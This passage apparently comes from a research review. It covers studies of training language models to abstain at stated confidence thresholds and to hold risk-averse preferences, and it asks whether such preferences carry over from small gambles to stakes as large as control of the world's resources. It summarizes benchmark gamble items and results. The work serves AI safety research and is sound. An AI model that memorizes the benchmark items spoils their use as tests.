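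Both versions also depended on the exact prompt. The training had taught the models to abstain after a familiar prompt, and adding the harmless sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the answer rate at a threshold of 0.75 to more than 90%. The failure may not be general, since a single run with Qwen2.5-7B did better than always abstaining at the unseen threshold of 0.75.

### Why models respond weakly

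**Poor confidence estimates** keep a model from applying a threshold well, but the models usually had more information than they used in their decisions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and applied the threshold outside the model. The average share of questions answered then fell from 46% at $t = 0.5$ to 4% at $t = 0.9$. Wu and colleagues had similar success when they trained their 4-billion-parameter model to state a confidence and let an outside rule compare it with the threshold.

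Supplying the probability didn't solve the problem either. Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them its chance of being correct, and asked them to give the answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Better confidence estimates would still make abstention more useful. When Moon calibrated the outside rule on one set of questions and applied it to another, the rule sometimes did worse than always abstaining. But bad estimates alone cannot explain why decisions barely change with the threshold.

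**Difficulty combining the steps.** *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested three language models from 2024 with a scoring rule that gave 0 points for a correct answer or a refusal and took away 1 for an error, so answering could never score higher than refusing. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs applied to opening one of four boxes, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

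A possible reason is that the models rarely calculated an expected value when they also had to work out an answer, although they were able to do the calculation. Across the payoffs tested, 4 of 100 sampled responses to the science questions included the calculation in their written reasoning, compared with 95 of 100 in the box task.

Being small doesn't fully explain why a model fails to respond to stakes, because a 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow explicit targets once its rewards suited the task. Larger models may need less help. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still did worse than they would have by always abstaining. But Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points and found that they typically abstained less than 1% of the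 time.

**Short training** remains a plausible explanation for the weak response in the runs by Terven and colleagues, each of which used 504 questions and 252 updates. The successful training on explicit targets made five passes over 30,000 examples.

Stopping training early can also mislead researchers about what a model will learn. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. It continued to abstain on more than 95% of the hard ones.

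Longer training is not enough to make a model sensitive to payoff size if the difference between payoffs is lost in the rewards. In the study of explicit targets, the versions that divided by the standard deviation or kept $b$ at 1 still treated the targets almost alike.

The division also does not explain every failure, since Mohamadi and colleagues trained their combined model without it. A likely obstacle, which they describe in their analysis, is that a single average level of caution is easier to learn and already earns much of the reward. Uncertain cases may also have been too rare to teach a rule for every penalty, since their version with no penalty already solved 88% of the problems. That seems less likely, because the separate models learned very different levels of caution from the same problems.

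### When every payoff grows together

All of these tests changed the ratio between payoffs in the prompt. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) changed the absolute size of the payoffs and kept the ratio and wording fixed. Models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying 50% or 150% of its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid $5 or $15 at the low end and $5 million or $15 million at the high end.

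The table shows approximately how much of the gamble's average value each model would give up to avoid the risk.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Near 0% | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

The four frontier models therefore respond to the absolute size of payoffs, but this doesn't show that they learned to do so from the size of their training rewards. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human behaviour from their training text, or that later training may have made them more cautious about serious consequences.

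Responding to payoff size is not necessarily an error, because ten times as much money is rarely ten times as good. Suppose a person has $1 million in savings and logarithmic utility, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. They would accept almost exactly $10 in place of the $10 gamble, but about $8.8 million in place of the $10 million gamble, which is 12% less. The same attitude to wealth can therefore produce more caution at higher stakes. The tester can check whether a model responds to large numbers as such by repeating the experiment with points that can't be exchanged for anything. If points are all that matters, ten times as many are ten times as good.

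A test should also compare the effect of payoff size with the effect of presentation. Mikaelson and colleagues found that, in a game played for tokens, Claude Opus 5's valuation of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the possible sure amounts together or separately. Relative to the size of the gamble, that shift is at least as large as the model's total change between $10 and $10 million.

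### From small gambles to astronomical ones

Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs works only if risk aversion learned from small payments extends to enormous stakes, because nobody can safely train a model by offering it real control of the world's resources. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of generalization with Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Their target was the utility curve Forethought uses as its running example, with $a = 0.01$ per dollar. They trained the model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, and its risk aversion generalized at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude.

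| Method | Safe option chosen at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No risk-aversion training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | About 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions where the best options are equally good) | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) | 39% |

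None of these methods trains a policy by reinforcement learning on numerical rewards, so the results are not evidence about how reward size affects PPO or GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. A developer could use its scores for reinforcement learning, but the policies in the table were not trained on them.

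The increase from 2% to 70% is also weaker evidence of sensitivity to absolute size than it may seem. On the target curve, a $1,000 prize already provides almost all the utility any prize can, so the best choice between two much larger prizes depends almost entirely on their probabilities. A model that had learned only to take the likelier prize would choose the safe option every time, regardless of prize size.

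One of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions has the same weakness. It offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and both options otherwise lose $70,000. The target agent takes the 86% chance because the loss is less likely and the difference between the gains hardly matters to it.

The earlier pair of choices would test sensitivity to payoff size more directly. The model would choose between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10, then face the same choice with both payments ten times larger. A model that always takes the safer option fails the first choice, where the target agent gambles, while one that always maximizes average money fails the second.

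Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the same curve through a description of the model's character. A copy of the model with this description in its prompt acted as a teacher, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on open-ended decisions. Here too, the student was not trained on payoffs, and it never saw the benchmark's menus of numerical gambles.

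The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to divide a budget. On these tests, the best students based on two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark's format. With two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. When the test no longer listed options to choose from, the directly trained models often reused the answer template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble.

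Dhoot and colleagues also used gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent. The right choice on these gambles depends on the exact payments and probabilities, so a general preference for safety is not enough. The student based on Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious on every one.
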